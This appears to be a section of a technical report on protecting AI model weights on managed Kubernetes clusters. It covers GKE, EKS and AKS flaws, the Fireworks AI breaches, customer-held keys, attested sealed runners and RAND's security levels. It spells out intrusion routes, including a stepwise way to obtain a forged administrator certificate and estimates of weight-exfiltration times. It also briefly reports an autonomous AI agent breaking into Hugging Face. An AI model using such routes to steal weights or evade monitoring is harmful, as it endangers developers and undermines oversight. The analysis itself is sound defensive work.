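In September 2026, Google disclosed a critical flaw that is directly relevant to checkpoints. GKE lets customers attach clusters that run outside Google's cloud, but the interface for attaching them did not check whether the caller had rights over the project (Google's term for a container of a customer's resources). According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, an attacker could attach a cluster to someone else's project and create workload identity tokens for service accounts there.

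The attacker needed to know the project's number and the names of a namespace and service account that had cloud permissions. These often appear in configuration files and logs. With them, an outsider could have taken on a training job's identity and read its checkpoints without touching the developer's nodes or API server. The attack would probably have left no trace in the developer's cluster logs. Google patched its servers and says it verified that nobody had exploited the flaw.

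Container escapes have also become a regular problem. Between April 30 and May 14, 2026, Google published bulletins on several Linux flaws that could let a program in a container take over its node. Google listed fixed versions of GKE for one flaw, CVE-2026-31431, four days after its April 30 bulletin. It took 63 days to do the same for Fragnesia, a flaw that affected nodes running Ubuntu. Google Cloud now advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary, and recommends GKE Sandbox, which puts an extra layer between the container and the node's operating system.

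In June 2026, Google disclosed several flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on GKE nodes. The flaws could let someone with permission to create pods run commands on the node or plant a false image in its local cache. For example, a contractor running an experiment could plant an altered image on a node that later joins the main training run. A training pod that accepts cached images could then start that image. Until customers could install the fix, Google advised them to make nodes check important images against a trusted registry every time.

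Google and an outside researcher disagree about whether another weakness, in Config Connector, is a flaw. Config Connector lets GKE users create Google Cloud resources by submitting Kubernetes objects, much as AWS Controllers for Kubernetes does on EKS. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* explains that Config Connector creates these resources with its own Google account, which may have far more permissions than the user who submitted the request. The researcher, Justin O'Leary, reported that an attacker could use this to take over a customer's whole Google Cloud organisation if the connector's account had organisation-level permissions. Google first rated the report as high priority but later decided the software was working as intended, according to ThreatCluster's *Google Denies Bug Bounty for Critical Kubernetes Flaw Still Unfixed* (2026).

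Google has a point, because the customer decides which permissions to give that account. But a developer who doesn't know about the problem could let a junior researcher grant themselves access to the checkpoints. The connector's account should have no permissions on the project that stores them.

Isolation between customers has also continued to fail. Omer Amiad of Focal Security described a flaw, CVE-2025-13292, that let an attacker read and write across customer boundaries in Apigee, Google's API management service. Apigee doesn't run training clusters, but like ACI it depends on keeping unrelated customers apart. Google publishes an unusually detailed list of GKE flaws, so the number of Google examples here doesn't show that GKE is less secure than EKS or AKS.

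At least nine smaller AI platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026, according to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). Read and McCarthy later added others, including NVIDIA's Brev, a service for setting up GPU machines. The Brev intrusion lasted 16 days and may have exposed SSH keys for customers' virtual machines.

Read and McCarthy found no single flaw behind the incidents. Three companies blamed stolen credentials, and one, Railway, believed that the attackers had gained extra privileges in its build system. The attackers mainly looked for AI model credentials, which they could resell, and tested some stolen keys within 30 minutes of the breach. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market for such credentials. A thief who searches a training platform for such credentials might also find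 the ones for its checkpoints.

### Which breaks would dedicated nodes have stopped?

The table compares two precautions. In the first, a developer reserves nodes that no other customer can use. In the second, the developer also puts its main training run in a separate cluster, with its own control plane, away from its less trusted users.

| Break | What the attacker went through | Reserved nodes | Separate cluster for the main run |
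|---|---|---|---|
| Azurescape | Control plane shared by many customers | No help, because customers already had them | Would have stopped it |
| AKS, 2024 | Node setup data | No help | Would have stopped a user of another cluster |
| GKE add-ons, 2023 | Provider's agents on the nodes | No help | Would have stopped a user of another cluster |
| Entra ID, 2025 | Identity service | No help | No help |
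| GKE workload identity, 2026 | Identity service | No help | No help |
| Linux and containerd escapes, 2026 | A node shared with the attacker | Stop other customers | Stops the developer's own users too |

Reserving nodes adds limited protection against these breaks. Only the container escapes depend on sharing a node, and reserved nodes keep out only other customers. The large providers already separate customers with virtual machines or whole physical machines, and a big training job usually fills its nodes.

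A separate cluster gives more protection because the AKS and GKE attacks don't reach beyond a single cluster. The two clusters need separate administrator accounts, though.

Neither precaution helps against a flaw in the identity service, because the attacker's permissions look legitimate. Rules that check something besides identity can still help. A network restriction on the storage should have stopped the GKE workload identity attack, because the attacker's requests would have come from outside the allowed network. It would have been less reliable against Mollema's attack, because a Global Administrator could have changed the restriction first. That change would have appeared in the logs, but the developer would have had to notice it before the attacker finished copying the data.

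### Has anyone stolen weights through a managed control plane?

No public case appears to show this. The closest is a breach at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other businesses.

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that criminals had used its internal credentials to reach secrets belonging to some customers. A second breach began on October 23 at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the attackers used that provider to reach the machines and run an unauthorised workload (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (Yang, 2026) reports that the data they accessed included unfinished model weights belonging to a small number of customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected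 data.

This looks a lot like the attack a developer with a managed cluster should fear, since the attackers broke into the provider, moved from there to the customer's machines and started a job. But these accounts don't name the provider or the systems the attackers used. They may have controlled the provider's scheduler or simply found an administrator's password. It is also unclear whether they copied a complete model or even wanted one, since their main aim was apparently to steal and resell access to AI models.

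Two Fireworks customers also traced intrusions to Fireworks credentials that they had chosen to accept. According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, Uber says that the attackers used valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment it had built for Fireworks, and that its alerts never went off. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (2026) reports that the code editor company Cursor traced an intrusion to a key held by Fireworks.

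Another AI company, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and several credentials but no evidence of tampering with public models. It doesn't mention stolen weights.

The absence of a confirmed case is some evidence that such thefts are rare. How strong it is depends on the chance that a theft would become public. Call that chance d, and let p be the probability that a developer would have given to such a theft before considering the lack of reports. After taking the silence into account, the probability is:

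p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 10%. If 90% of thefts would come to light, the absence of reports reduces the probability to about 1%. If 20% would come to light, it reduces the probability only to about 8%. These numbers are made up, but the chance of discovery does depend on who the thief is. Criminals who resell access leave large bills and angry customers, so their thefts tend to be discovered. A government that wanted a copy of a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice because it would still have its own copy.

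Victims and providers also have reasons to say little. Zeabur, one of the platforms breached in October, published a full account and is closing because of the incident. Customers who are warned may still wait for the details. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) records that Fireworks first told Notion on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small set of its data, which turned out to be test data. Notion learned the full extent on November 8, 15 days after the attackers reached Fireworks' machines.

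A provider's assurance that nobody exploited a flaw is more credible if the attack would have left records on the provider's own systems. Attaching a foreign cluster to a Google project goes through Google's servers, so Google was in a good position to check. The GKE add-on attack would have happened inside customers' clusters, where a program that reads a token from a directory may leave no trace. With the Entra ID flaw, customers had no logs of the early steps and had to trust Microsoft's. A developer is more likely to detect a theft if it compares each large read of a checkpoint with known restarts and evaluations.

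## Google Kubernetes Engine: customer-held keys and attested hardware

Google offers GKE customers two ways to depend less on the people and software that run their clusters. With GKE control plane authority, the customer supplies the keys used to create identities in a cluster and can see more of what Google's engineers do there. GKE Hypercluster, which Google announced in April 2026, can run jobs on sealed machines that get a model's weights only if they are running approved code.

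Control plane authority mainly helps a customer detect an intruder. Hypercluster could go further by keeping the weights secret even from someone who controls the scheduler.

### Keys that create identities

A Kubernetes cluster accepts a token or certificate if the right key has signed it, so anyone who can use that key can create new identities. Google normally manages these keys. Under control plane authority, customers create them in Cloud KMS, Google's key service, and set up their own certificate authorities (CAs), which use the keys to sign certificates. Google Cloud describes the job of each:

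| Key or authority | What it signs | What someone could do by misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Service account signing key | Tokens that pods use to identify themselves | Pose as any service account, including the training job's |
| Cluster CA | Certificates for kubelets and for other approved requests | Pose as a node or an administrator |
| etcd peer CA | Certificates that copies of etcd use with one another | Pose as a copy of the database |
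| etcd API CA | Certificates for connections to etcd | Read or change the cluster's records directly |
| Aggregation CA | Certificates for connections between the API server and extension servers | Pose as the API server to an extension server |

The customer also names a verification key, which the API server uses to check tokens. It is normally the same as the signing key, but GKE has a separate setting for it so that customers can change keys more safely.

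The customer controls who may use these keys, but the keys stay inside Google's key service. Google Cloud's *Run your own certificate authorities and keys in GKE* recommends putting them in a separate project from the cluster, so that the people who administer the cluster don't also control its keys. Customers can turn the feature on only when they create a cluster, so a developer with a training run already under way would have to move the job to a new cluster to use it.

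Customers can also supply one key for the disks of the control plane machines, including the disk that holds etcd, and another for the etcd backup that Google keeps for emergencies. This option is available in 14 regions. Like the customer-managed disk keys on HyperPod, these keys protect a copied disk or backup, but not data on a running machine.

Boot disks encrypted with a customer's key also use a confidential disk mode. Visinescu, summarising NCC Group's review of that mode, lists only two places where the disk's data key is readable: Google's key hardware and a protected enclave on the machine that handles reads and writes. An engineer who copied the disk should therefore not find the key on an ordinary storage server.

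### An intruder asks for an administrator's identity

Suppose an intruder has taken over part of the control plane. They can already do a lot of damage, but they want an administrator's certificate so that they can come back after Google repairs the machine. They could get one like this:

1. The intruder writes a certificate request for a made-up user in system:masters, the group whose members skip Kubernetes' permission checks.
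2. They send it to the customer's cluster CA through the GKE service agent, the account that GKE uses to act in the customer's project.
3. The CA confirms that the service agent may request certificates. It then asks Cloud KMS to sign a digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents.
4. Cloud KMS signs the digest, and the intruder receives a valid certificate.

The CAs and Cloud KMS would normally grant an intruder's requests if they came from the service agent's account. During setup, the customer has to let the service agent use the token-signing key and request certificates from the CAs, because the control plane needs a new certificate when a node joins and a new token when a pod starts. The access policy can check which account is making a request, but not whether an intruder is using that account. A customer might be able to write a CA policy that rejects requests for system:masters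 certificates, if GKE doesn't need any itself.

Customer-held keys still make the intruder's work harder. The private key stays in Cloud KMS, so the intruder can't copy it and later forge identities on their own computer. They have to request each signature while they have access, and each request should leave a record.

Google Cloud's *Verify identity issuance and usage* explains how to trace a certificate through four logs:

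| Log | What it records | Could the intruder avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| GKE identity issuance log | The certificate's ID and fingerprint | Possibly, by contacting the CA directly |
| CA log | The certificate's fingerprint and the digest sent for signing | Only by also compromising the CA service |
| Cloud KMS log | The digest that the key signed | Only by also compromising Cloud KMS |
| Kubernetes API log | Each request made with the certificate | Yes, if they control the API server |

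The customer can match the entries because the same fingerprint appears in the GKE and CA logs, and the same digest appears in the CA and KMS logs. If the CA issued a certificate that isn't in the GKE log, somebody probably bypassed the normal process. If the intruder used the normal process, the entries in all the logs will match, and the customer will notice only if it checks for administrators it doesn't recognise.

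A forged service account token would be harder to investigate. Cloud KMS signs only the token's digest, and its log doesn't show which account the token names. If the intruder called Cloud KMS directly, the customer would see that the token-signing key had signed something that the GKE log didn't record, but couldn't tell whether the token belonged to the main training job or a minor monitoring program.

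Finding that one entry requires software. If a cluster has 10,000 pods and each gets a new token every hour, the log gains 240,000 legitimate entries a day. The customer also has to enable the audit logs before an attack, for each of the services involved. GKE keeps the issuance log for 400 days, and customers can copy it elsewhere to keep it longer.

A customer that finds a false certificate can't revoke it, because the Kubernetes API server doesn't check lists of revoked certificates. The customer has to create a new cluster CA and update the cluster to use it. For a false token, the customer can replace the signing key and stop accepting tokens signed by the old one. After either change, legitimate nodes or pods will need new credentials.

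In an emergency, the customer could remove the service agent's permission to use the keys. This would stop the intruder from getting new identities, but existing ones would keep working until they expired. The cluster would also soon have trouble starting pods and adding nodes. GKE doesn't prevent customers from deleting keys that a cluster is using, so a careless or hostile administrator of the key project could also stop a training run.

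None of this would remove an intruder who still controlled the API server. That intruder could start pods without a new identity and make the server accept a certificate it should reject. Control plane authority is most useful against someone with partial or temporary control.

### Watching Google's engineers and checking their machines

Google's engineers can log in to GKE control plane machines, whereas AWS says its staff cannot do this on EKS. Customers with GKE control plane authority can check these logins using the machine's SSH log, its network connection records, and Google's log of staff actions, called Access Transparency. If an SSH session appears in the machine's log but not in Access Transparency, the customer should ask Google to explain it.

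Eligible customers can also enrol in Augmented Access Approval, which adds details of SSH commands to the logs and approval requests. This would help a customer tell a routine repair from an attempt to read secrets. These records are less useful against an outsider who exploits a flaw in the API server, because that attacker may never open an SSH session.

Customers can also check which software the control plane machines started with, without using their own keys or paying extra. Google Cloud's *Verify GKE control plane VM integrity* describes two checks. Each machine compares its boot sequence with a known good one and logs the result. GKE also logs the ID of the machine image, and Google publishes a signed statement about each official image. Customers can use an open-source tool to confirm that the logged image has a valid statement.

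Passing the check shows that the machine started from an official image that other customers also use. The check should therefore detect an altered image that an intruder gave to one customer, but not a malicious change that Google released to everyone.

The signed statement also certifies that the image meets Level 2 of SLSA, an industry framework for secure software builds. Level 2 guards against tampering after the build, but protection against tampering during the build starts at Level 3. Part of the risk from an intruder who controls the build system therefore remains, a risk that NCC Group excluded from its EKS review.

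The boot check ends when the operating system's kernel takes over, so it would not detect an intruder who breaks into a machine that is already running, though the intruder's changes might disappear at the next restart. Google also writes the logs and signs the statements, so the checks work best against an attacker who controls only some of Google's systems.

### From 65,000 nodes to 256,000

GKE supported clusters of up to 65,000 nodes in late 2024, and Google tested one with 130,000 nodes a year later. With Hypercluster, a single control plane can manage a million accelerator chips on 256,000 nodes across several regions, according to Google Cloud's announcement. An EKS cluster supports fewer nodes but can hold more chips.

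InfoQ (2026) reports that AI developers have been splitting their hardware among hundreds of disconnected clusters, which are hard to operate. If they combined the clusters, an intruder in one control plane could interfere with machines in several regions, so it would help a great deal if that control plane couldn't read the weights.

Google has replaced etcd in its largest clusters with a storage system based on Spanner, its distributed database. The customer-held disk keys cover etcd where the control plane runs it, so a customer planning a cluster of this size should ask Google which key protects the cluster's records.

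### Why encrypting memory is not enough

GKE already offers nodes that encrypt their memory, using AMD and Intel technologies that protect a virtual machine's memory from the physical host. Google Cloud's *Encrypt workload data in-use with Confidential GKE Nodes* lists these technologies.

These nodes don't change the security of the control plane. Each still runs a kubelet inside the protected virtual machine, and the kubelet executes instructions from the API server. An intruder in the API server could therefore have the kubelet start a privileged pod inside the encrypted boundary, where the weights are.

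Hypercluster runs the kubelet on a separate machine from the jobs. In Google Cloud's description, control nodes are ordinary members of the Kubernetes cluster and run the kubelets, while linked runners have the accelerators and run the jobs. The runners have no kubelet, use a separate private network and don't appear in the API server as nodes. One control node can manage several runners, and the API server tracks only the control nodes, so the cluster can grow very large.

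Runners come in two configurations. In the default one, administrators and Google's emergency staff can log in over SSH, so it offers little extra secrecy. In the sealed one, the operating system blocks SSH and shells inside containers, and the customer writes a policy specifying which workloads may run. Moyer and Nakamoto (2026), two Google engineers, explain that scheduling stays on an unsealed "parent" node while the sensitive job runs in a sealed virtual machine, so researchers can still describe jobs as pods and use Kubernetes' network policies.

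### How a sealed machine gets the key

The weights stay encrypted until a machine proves what software it is running. This proof, called attestation, begins with measurements, which are hashes of the software the machine loads. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the input changes. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Caliptra, a component built into processors and accelerators that measures a chip's firmware and settings and signs the results with a hardware-protected key.

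Many security chips combine the measurements into one value. Let r be the value so far, c the next piece of software, H the hash function and ‖ the operation of joining two values. Before running c, the machine computes:

r(new) = H(r(old) ‖ H(c))

Software that loads later can add to this value but can't restore an earlier one. If an intruder replaced the operating system, the final value would differ from the expected one, and the altered system couldn't hide the change.

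Google Cloud describes the main parts of the process for sealed runners. Put together in the usual order, they work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights under a key held in Google's key hardware and puts them in Cloud Storage. The access policies for the storage bucket and the key admit only attested workloads.
2. A runner starts, and its hardware measures the firmware and operating system.
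3. The control plane assigns a job to the runner. The runner checks the job against the customer's policy, which might require a signed container image or a particular pod specification.
4. An attestation agent on the runner sends measurements of the firmware and workload to a service called Google Cloud Attestation.
5. The service checks the measurements and returns a signed token that states what it found.
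6. The job presents the token, which lets it read the encrypted weights and have the key service decrypt them. They become readable only inside the protected machine.

In practice, as with HyperPod's disks, the key in step 1 would probably encrypt only a data key, which would encrypt the weights themselves.

NVIDIA describes a similar process for its GPUs. Software on the machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, and a verifier releases a secret if the evidence is acceptable. NVIDIA tells customers to set up the verifier in an environment they trust. In Hypercluster, Google operates the verifier, so the customer depends on Google to check Google's own machines.

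### How a scheduler can place a job it cannot read

On an ordinary cluster, an intruder in the API server can read a checkpoint by signing a token for the training job. In the sealed configuration, reading the checkpoint also requires proof of which software the job is running, and the scheduler can't supply that proof.

The scheduler needs the number of accelerators a job requires, their locations and the image to start, but it doesn't need the weights. It can send this information to a control node, and the job can obtain the key after it starts on the runner.

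The table compares what an intruder with full control of the API server could do in each case, assuming the sealed configuration works as Google describes.

| What the intruder tries | Ordinary GKE node | Sealed runner |
|---|---|---|
| Start a privileged pod beside the training job | Works | The customer's policy should reject it |
| Open a shell in the trainer's container | Works | The operating system blocks it |
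| Sign a token for the training job and read its checkpoint | Works | Fails without attestation |
| Replace the training image | Works | Fails if the policy requires a signed image |
| Start a signed image with different instructions | Works | Fails only if the policy also fixes the instructions |
| Delete the training job | Works | Works |

If the policy accepts any image the developer has signed, an intruder could start the genuine training image with a command that copies the weights, and the machine would still pass attestation (second-to-last row). The developer should therefore specify the allowed command, settings and storage locations in the policy, as well as the image, and remove old images with known flaws from the approved list.

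Google Cloud says the sealed configuration can also protect weights from the customer's own administrators. But someone has to approve new training code and maintain the key's access policy, and that person could approve a program that copies the weights. A developer would need to divide these powers between people, much as AWS requires a second person to approve changes to its administrative tools.

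### Which accelerators have hardware protection?

Google's TPUs, the accelerators it designs, use the Titanium Intelligence Enclave in the sealed configuration, while GPUs use NVIDIA Confidential Computing. An "enclave" is usually an area of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, but Google's descriptions suggest that the TPU version originally worked differently.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the enclave as part of a service that answers requests from phones. The enclave covers Trillium, the sixth generation of TPUs, and later generations. Google calls it a hardened platform with protections "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, meaning hardware-isolated computing). The April 2026 announcement calls the enclave "software-hardened", while InfoQ describes its security as "hardware-attested". These descriptions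 are compatible if the software keeps intruders out and the hardware proves which software is running.

In November 2026, Google announced 8tx, a TPU system that appears to add stronger isolation. Google and AMD call it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The host's AMD processor checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. TechRadar also notes that important security details remain unpublished, and that Google's documentation still said customers couldn't attach TPUs to its standard Confidential VMs.

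If an attacker finds a flaw in the software beneath the job, hardware isolation should still prevent that software from reading the job's memory. On a software-hardened system, the flaw might expose the weights, depending on where it is. A developer should therefore ask which protections apply to the TPU generation it plans to rent.

The 8tx uses the same chip as Google's training TPU, the 8t, and Google also promotes the 8tx for fine-tuning models on private data. Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that Google has begun letting customers put TPUs in their own data centres, and TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to do this with the 8tx. Attestation would then help protect weights from the data centre's operator.

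### Traffic between chips

The 8tx has 216 GB of memory per chip, so the 2 TB of weights in the earlier trillion-parameter example would need at least ten chips, and training would need many more. With fully sharded data parallelism, anyone who could read enough of the traffic between those chips could reconstruct the model.

Google's Titanium document lists an insider who taps a network cable among the threats to its data centres, and sets the principle that Google should distrust every connector, circuit board and cable outside the chip package. Private AI Compute encrypts traffic between machines after each one has checked the other's attestation. AMD says the 8tx keeps weights and intermediate data encrypted in transit, according to TechRadar.

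Google Cloud says Hypercluster customers can require proof of attestation when workloads exchange encrypted data. Its overview doesn't describe how Hypercluster protects the fast links between TPUs or GPUs during training. Those links carry far more data than ordinary network connections, so encryption could slow training unless the hardware does it efficiently. Google claims a near-zero performance penalty for the 8tx, but that figure doesn't show which links are encrypted on other systems.

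### Checkpoints and debugging

In Google's examples of the sealed configuration, a developer uploads the encrypted weights of a finished model, and the sealed machine decrypts them to answer queries. Google also gives a very large training job as an example of what linked runners can do, but does not explain how a sealed trainer should write its checkpoints.

A training job could encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves the sealed machine and allow only attested jobs to decrypt it. In the trillion-parameter example, it would have to encrypt about 14 TB each time. Every other program that reads a checkpoint, such as an evaluation job or a tool that rearranges its shards, would also need to run on a sealed machine. If the developer kept an unencrypted copy, an intruder could steal it without breaking into a sealed machine.

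Encryption also wouldn't stop an intruder from replacing a new checkpoint with an older one, because the old file would still be valid and the trainer could decrypt it. To detect the swap, the trainer would have to record the latest version somewhere the intruder couldn't change.

Debugging may be the biggest practical obstacle. Google warns that customers must accept "increased operational friction", because sealed machines lack many monitoring features and administrators can't log in to find out why a job failed. If a long run like Beam's failed because of a subtle software error, engineers would probably want to inspect the failed process, whose memory contains the weights. A finished model running stable software should be much easier to seal.

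### Who vouches for Google's software?

The customer can sign its own containers, but Google supplies the operating system, runs the attestation service and stores the decryption keys. In clusters that use TPUs, Google also designs the accelerator. Attestation can prove that a machine is running Google's official software, but the customer still has to trust that software.

The most useful outside evidence is NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute, the platform that includes the TPU enclave. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found that the system gives users strong protection against malicious insiders, even those who control the software beneath the virtual machines. They examined the overall design of the TPU platform but excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform. Their review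 also predates Hypercluster and concerns users' queries rather than developers' weights.

In Private AI Compute, a program called Borg Prime checks attestations and issues the tokens that servers use to trust one another. It also schedules all tasks on Google's internal network. Anderson and colleagues explain that if Google as an organisation wanted to extract users' data, it could make Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to an altered server.

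Google hasn't documented whether Hypercluster's TPU enclaves depend on Borg Prime. If they do, the customer would be protected from an intruder in its Kubernetes control plane but would still depend on another scheduler it cannot see. NCC Group found that Google's procedures should stop a single insider from compromising Borg Prime. That finding doesn't cover an order from senior management, as in the theft that Habryka imagined.

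Anderson and colleagues consider this dependence unavoidable for now. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, or divide a computation among several companies so that none of them sees the data. These methods handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. In practice, the accelerator has to work on unencrypted data, so the customer has to trust its manufacturer.

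In a conference session, *GKE hypercluster*, Google Cloud promises that weights will be "cryptographically invisible" to cloud providers and platform administrators. That claim looks too strong. If the system works as described, individual Google engineers should be unable to read the weights, but the evidence doesn't show that Google as a whole would be unable to.

The same session describes Hypercluster as co-designed with Anthropic, and Moyer and Nakamoto say the design had to meet Anthropic's security needs and scale. This is a good sign that the product addresses the problems of a company with valuable weights, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic trains its models on sealed machines. Hypercluster is in private general availability, meaning Google considers it ready for production use but offers it only to customers it approves, so a smaller developer may not be able to get it.

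### What an intruder could still do

An intruder in the control plane could stop a sealed training run as easily as an ordinary one, because the control nodes that start and stop jobs aren't sealed. The intruder could delete the job, keep it waiting for accelerators or place its parts so far apart that training became very slow. Someone who could destroy the decryption key might do permanent damage, because the developer could no longer open its encrypted checkpoints. In its instructions for control plane authority, Google advises customers to keep the default delay before Cloud KMS destroys a key, which leaves time to notice a mistake.

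The control plane also has to hold each job's name, image, number of accelerators, and start and stop times. Storage records may also reveal the size of the checkpoints, since encryption hardly changes a file's length. An intruder who saw a 14 TB checkpoint and guessed that the trainer used Adam at 14 bytes per parameter could estimate that the model had about a trillion parameters. A competitor might find this information valuable even without the weights.

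Other information could leak through side channels, such as the timing of operations or the way programs use shared hardware. Google's Titanium document lists attackers who use side channels to look for encryption keys in memory. NCC Group found a timing weakness in the component of Private AI Compute that hides users' internet addresses. The weakness might reveal which user had sent a request, although NCC Group judged it hard to exploit, and it is weak evidence about whether somebody could extract weights. Giving a whole machine to one customer should remove some of these risks, but an intruder who controls the host or the network could still measure traffic.

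Flaws in the approved program may be the most likely way to lose the weights from a sealed machine, because attestation shows only that the machine is running that program. For example, if a training library runs commands hidden in a malicious data file, an attacker who can add a file to the training data could run code inside the sealed machine after it has received the key. The software's measurements would still look correct because they were taken before the attack.

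Sealing the machine would also make this attack harder to investigate, since nobody could log in to see what was running. The developer would have to rely on network limits and on whatever logs the approved program sends out. Private AI Compute blocks outgoing data, including logs and crash reports, unless a policy allows it. A developer using sealed runners should do the same, with outbound rules that the Kubernetes control plane can't change.

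## What weight-security standards ask of compute providers

A developer that trains on a managed cluster has to decide which attackers to keep out. Stopping a criminal gang costs far less than stopping an intelligence agency, and the choice affects how much of the control plane another company can safely run. Anthropic's safety policy and the newest draft standards both use the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

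### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Their rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
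| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels are defined by type of attacker, so they don't depend on which company runs the scheduler. But several of RAND's recommendations are harder to follow on rented machines.

Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and to let fewer people access the weights. Selling a model through several clouds makes both harder. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude, and Habryka infers from the regions where Amazon and Google offer it that its weights are in a large number of those two companies' data centres.

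RAND also recommends hardening the interfaces that people and programs use to access a model, so that nobody can extract the weights through them. This most obviously applies to the interface that receives customers' questions, but the API server on an ordinary Kubernetes cluster exposes the weights much more, because it can run commands inside the trainer's container.

Two other recommendations are confidential computing, in which hardware protects the weights while a machine uses them, and programmes to detect malicious insiders. A developer has to rely on the provider to vet the provider's engineers. Confidential computing is more useful here because it can limit what the provider's software reads.

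For SL5, RAND adds physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks, and special hardware for holding weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposes a national effort to reach that level, partly because AI will make weaker attackers more capable.

### Attacks that pass through a provider

RAND's report lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, explains that RAND also estimated how feasible each attack is for each type of attacker. At least six of the categories include a route through a compute provider:

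| RAND's category | A route through the provider |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploit a flaw in the API server and start a pod |
| Compromising credentials | Steal the login of an account that manages EKS add-ons |
| Undermining access control | Act as another customer's administrator, as the Entra ID flaw allowed |
| Physical access | Read a node's memory in the provider's building |
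| Supply chain | Slip an altered API server into the deployment pipeline |
| Human intelligence | Bribe or threaten an engineer who is on call |

A well-funded attacker would probably combine several of these routes, for example by bribing an engineer to learn which accounts the deployment pipeline uses. The developer can't completely close any of them by itself.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research methods and design knowledge, which are also worth stealing. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A managed control plane often handles container images that include the training code, so a system that hides only the weights from the provider could still expose the methods used to develop the model.

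### The SL5 drafts and government guidance

The SL5 Task Force, hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is turning RAND's highest security level into a technical standard. Its work covers machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, according to IST's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Version 0.1 of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* concentrates on measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware.

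RAND's 2024 report is mainly about theft. The draft's *Threat Model* also covers the integrity and availability of AI models and treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider. This broader scope fits managed control planes better, because an intruder in one can sabotage a training run without copying anything.

The draft's *Security Architecture* puts the weights in an enclave, a protected zone with a physical limit on the bandwidth across its boundary. The limit should keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. A simple calculation shows what this would mean for a scheduler outside the enclave. Suppose it manages 1,000 nodes, and each node sends it 2 KB of status information every ten seconds:

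1,000 × 2,000 bytes ÷ 10 seconds = 200,000 bytes per second

If the link can carry only that much, copying out the 2 TB of weights from the earlier example would take:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 200,000 bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The same theft took 27 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. Over the enclave's slower link, an intruder could save time by rounding each 16-bit weight to 4 bits, but would still need 29 days and would have to displace all the legitimate traffic, which somebody should notice. The developer would have to keep most logs and measurements inside the enclave, since the link could not carry them.

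A narrow link is much less useful against sabotage. A command to delete a job or change its settings is a few kilobytes at most, so an outside scheduler could still send one.

The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a list of security controls, probably doesn't rule out a provider-run control plane altogether. It starts from IL6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. AWS already operates clouds for classified work, and Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, lists versions of Claude in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

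An ordinary regional service would be a poor fit, however. The SL5 draft calls for facilities to follow parts of ICD 705, the rules US intelligence agencies use for secure buildings. A provider would most likely have to run a separate control plane inside the enclave, with its own vetted staff, and give up some of the savings from serving many customers with one system.

The draft's *Open Questions* include whether anyone can secure fast network connections between the sites of a very large cluster. If not, companies would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites. Google's Hypercluster can manage accelerators in several regions from one control plane, but a developer that wanted SL5 might have to keep each training run at a single site.

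The US government has also begun to write guidance. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the threats to AI data centres with existing security practices for supercomputers. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and proposes basic security recommendations. NIST published it in July and took comments until September 25. A provider can't yet use it to certify that a training cluster would withstand an attack by a state.

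### Are a provider's employees "insiders"?

ASL-3 is the stronger of Anthropic's two sets of protections for its models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that ASL-3 would make models "highly protected" against most attempts to steal their weights. The attackers it covered included corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

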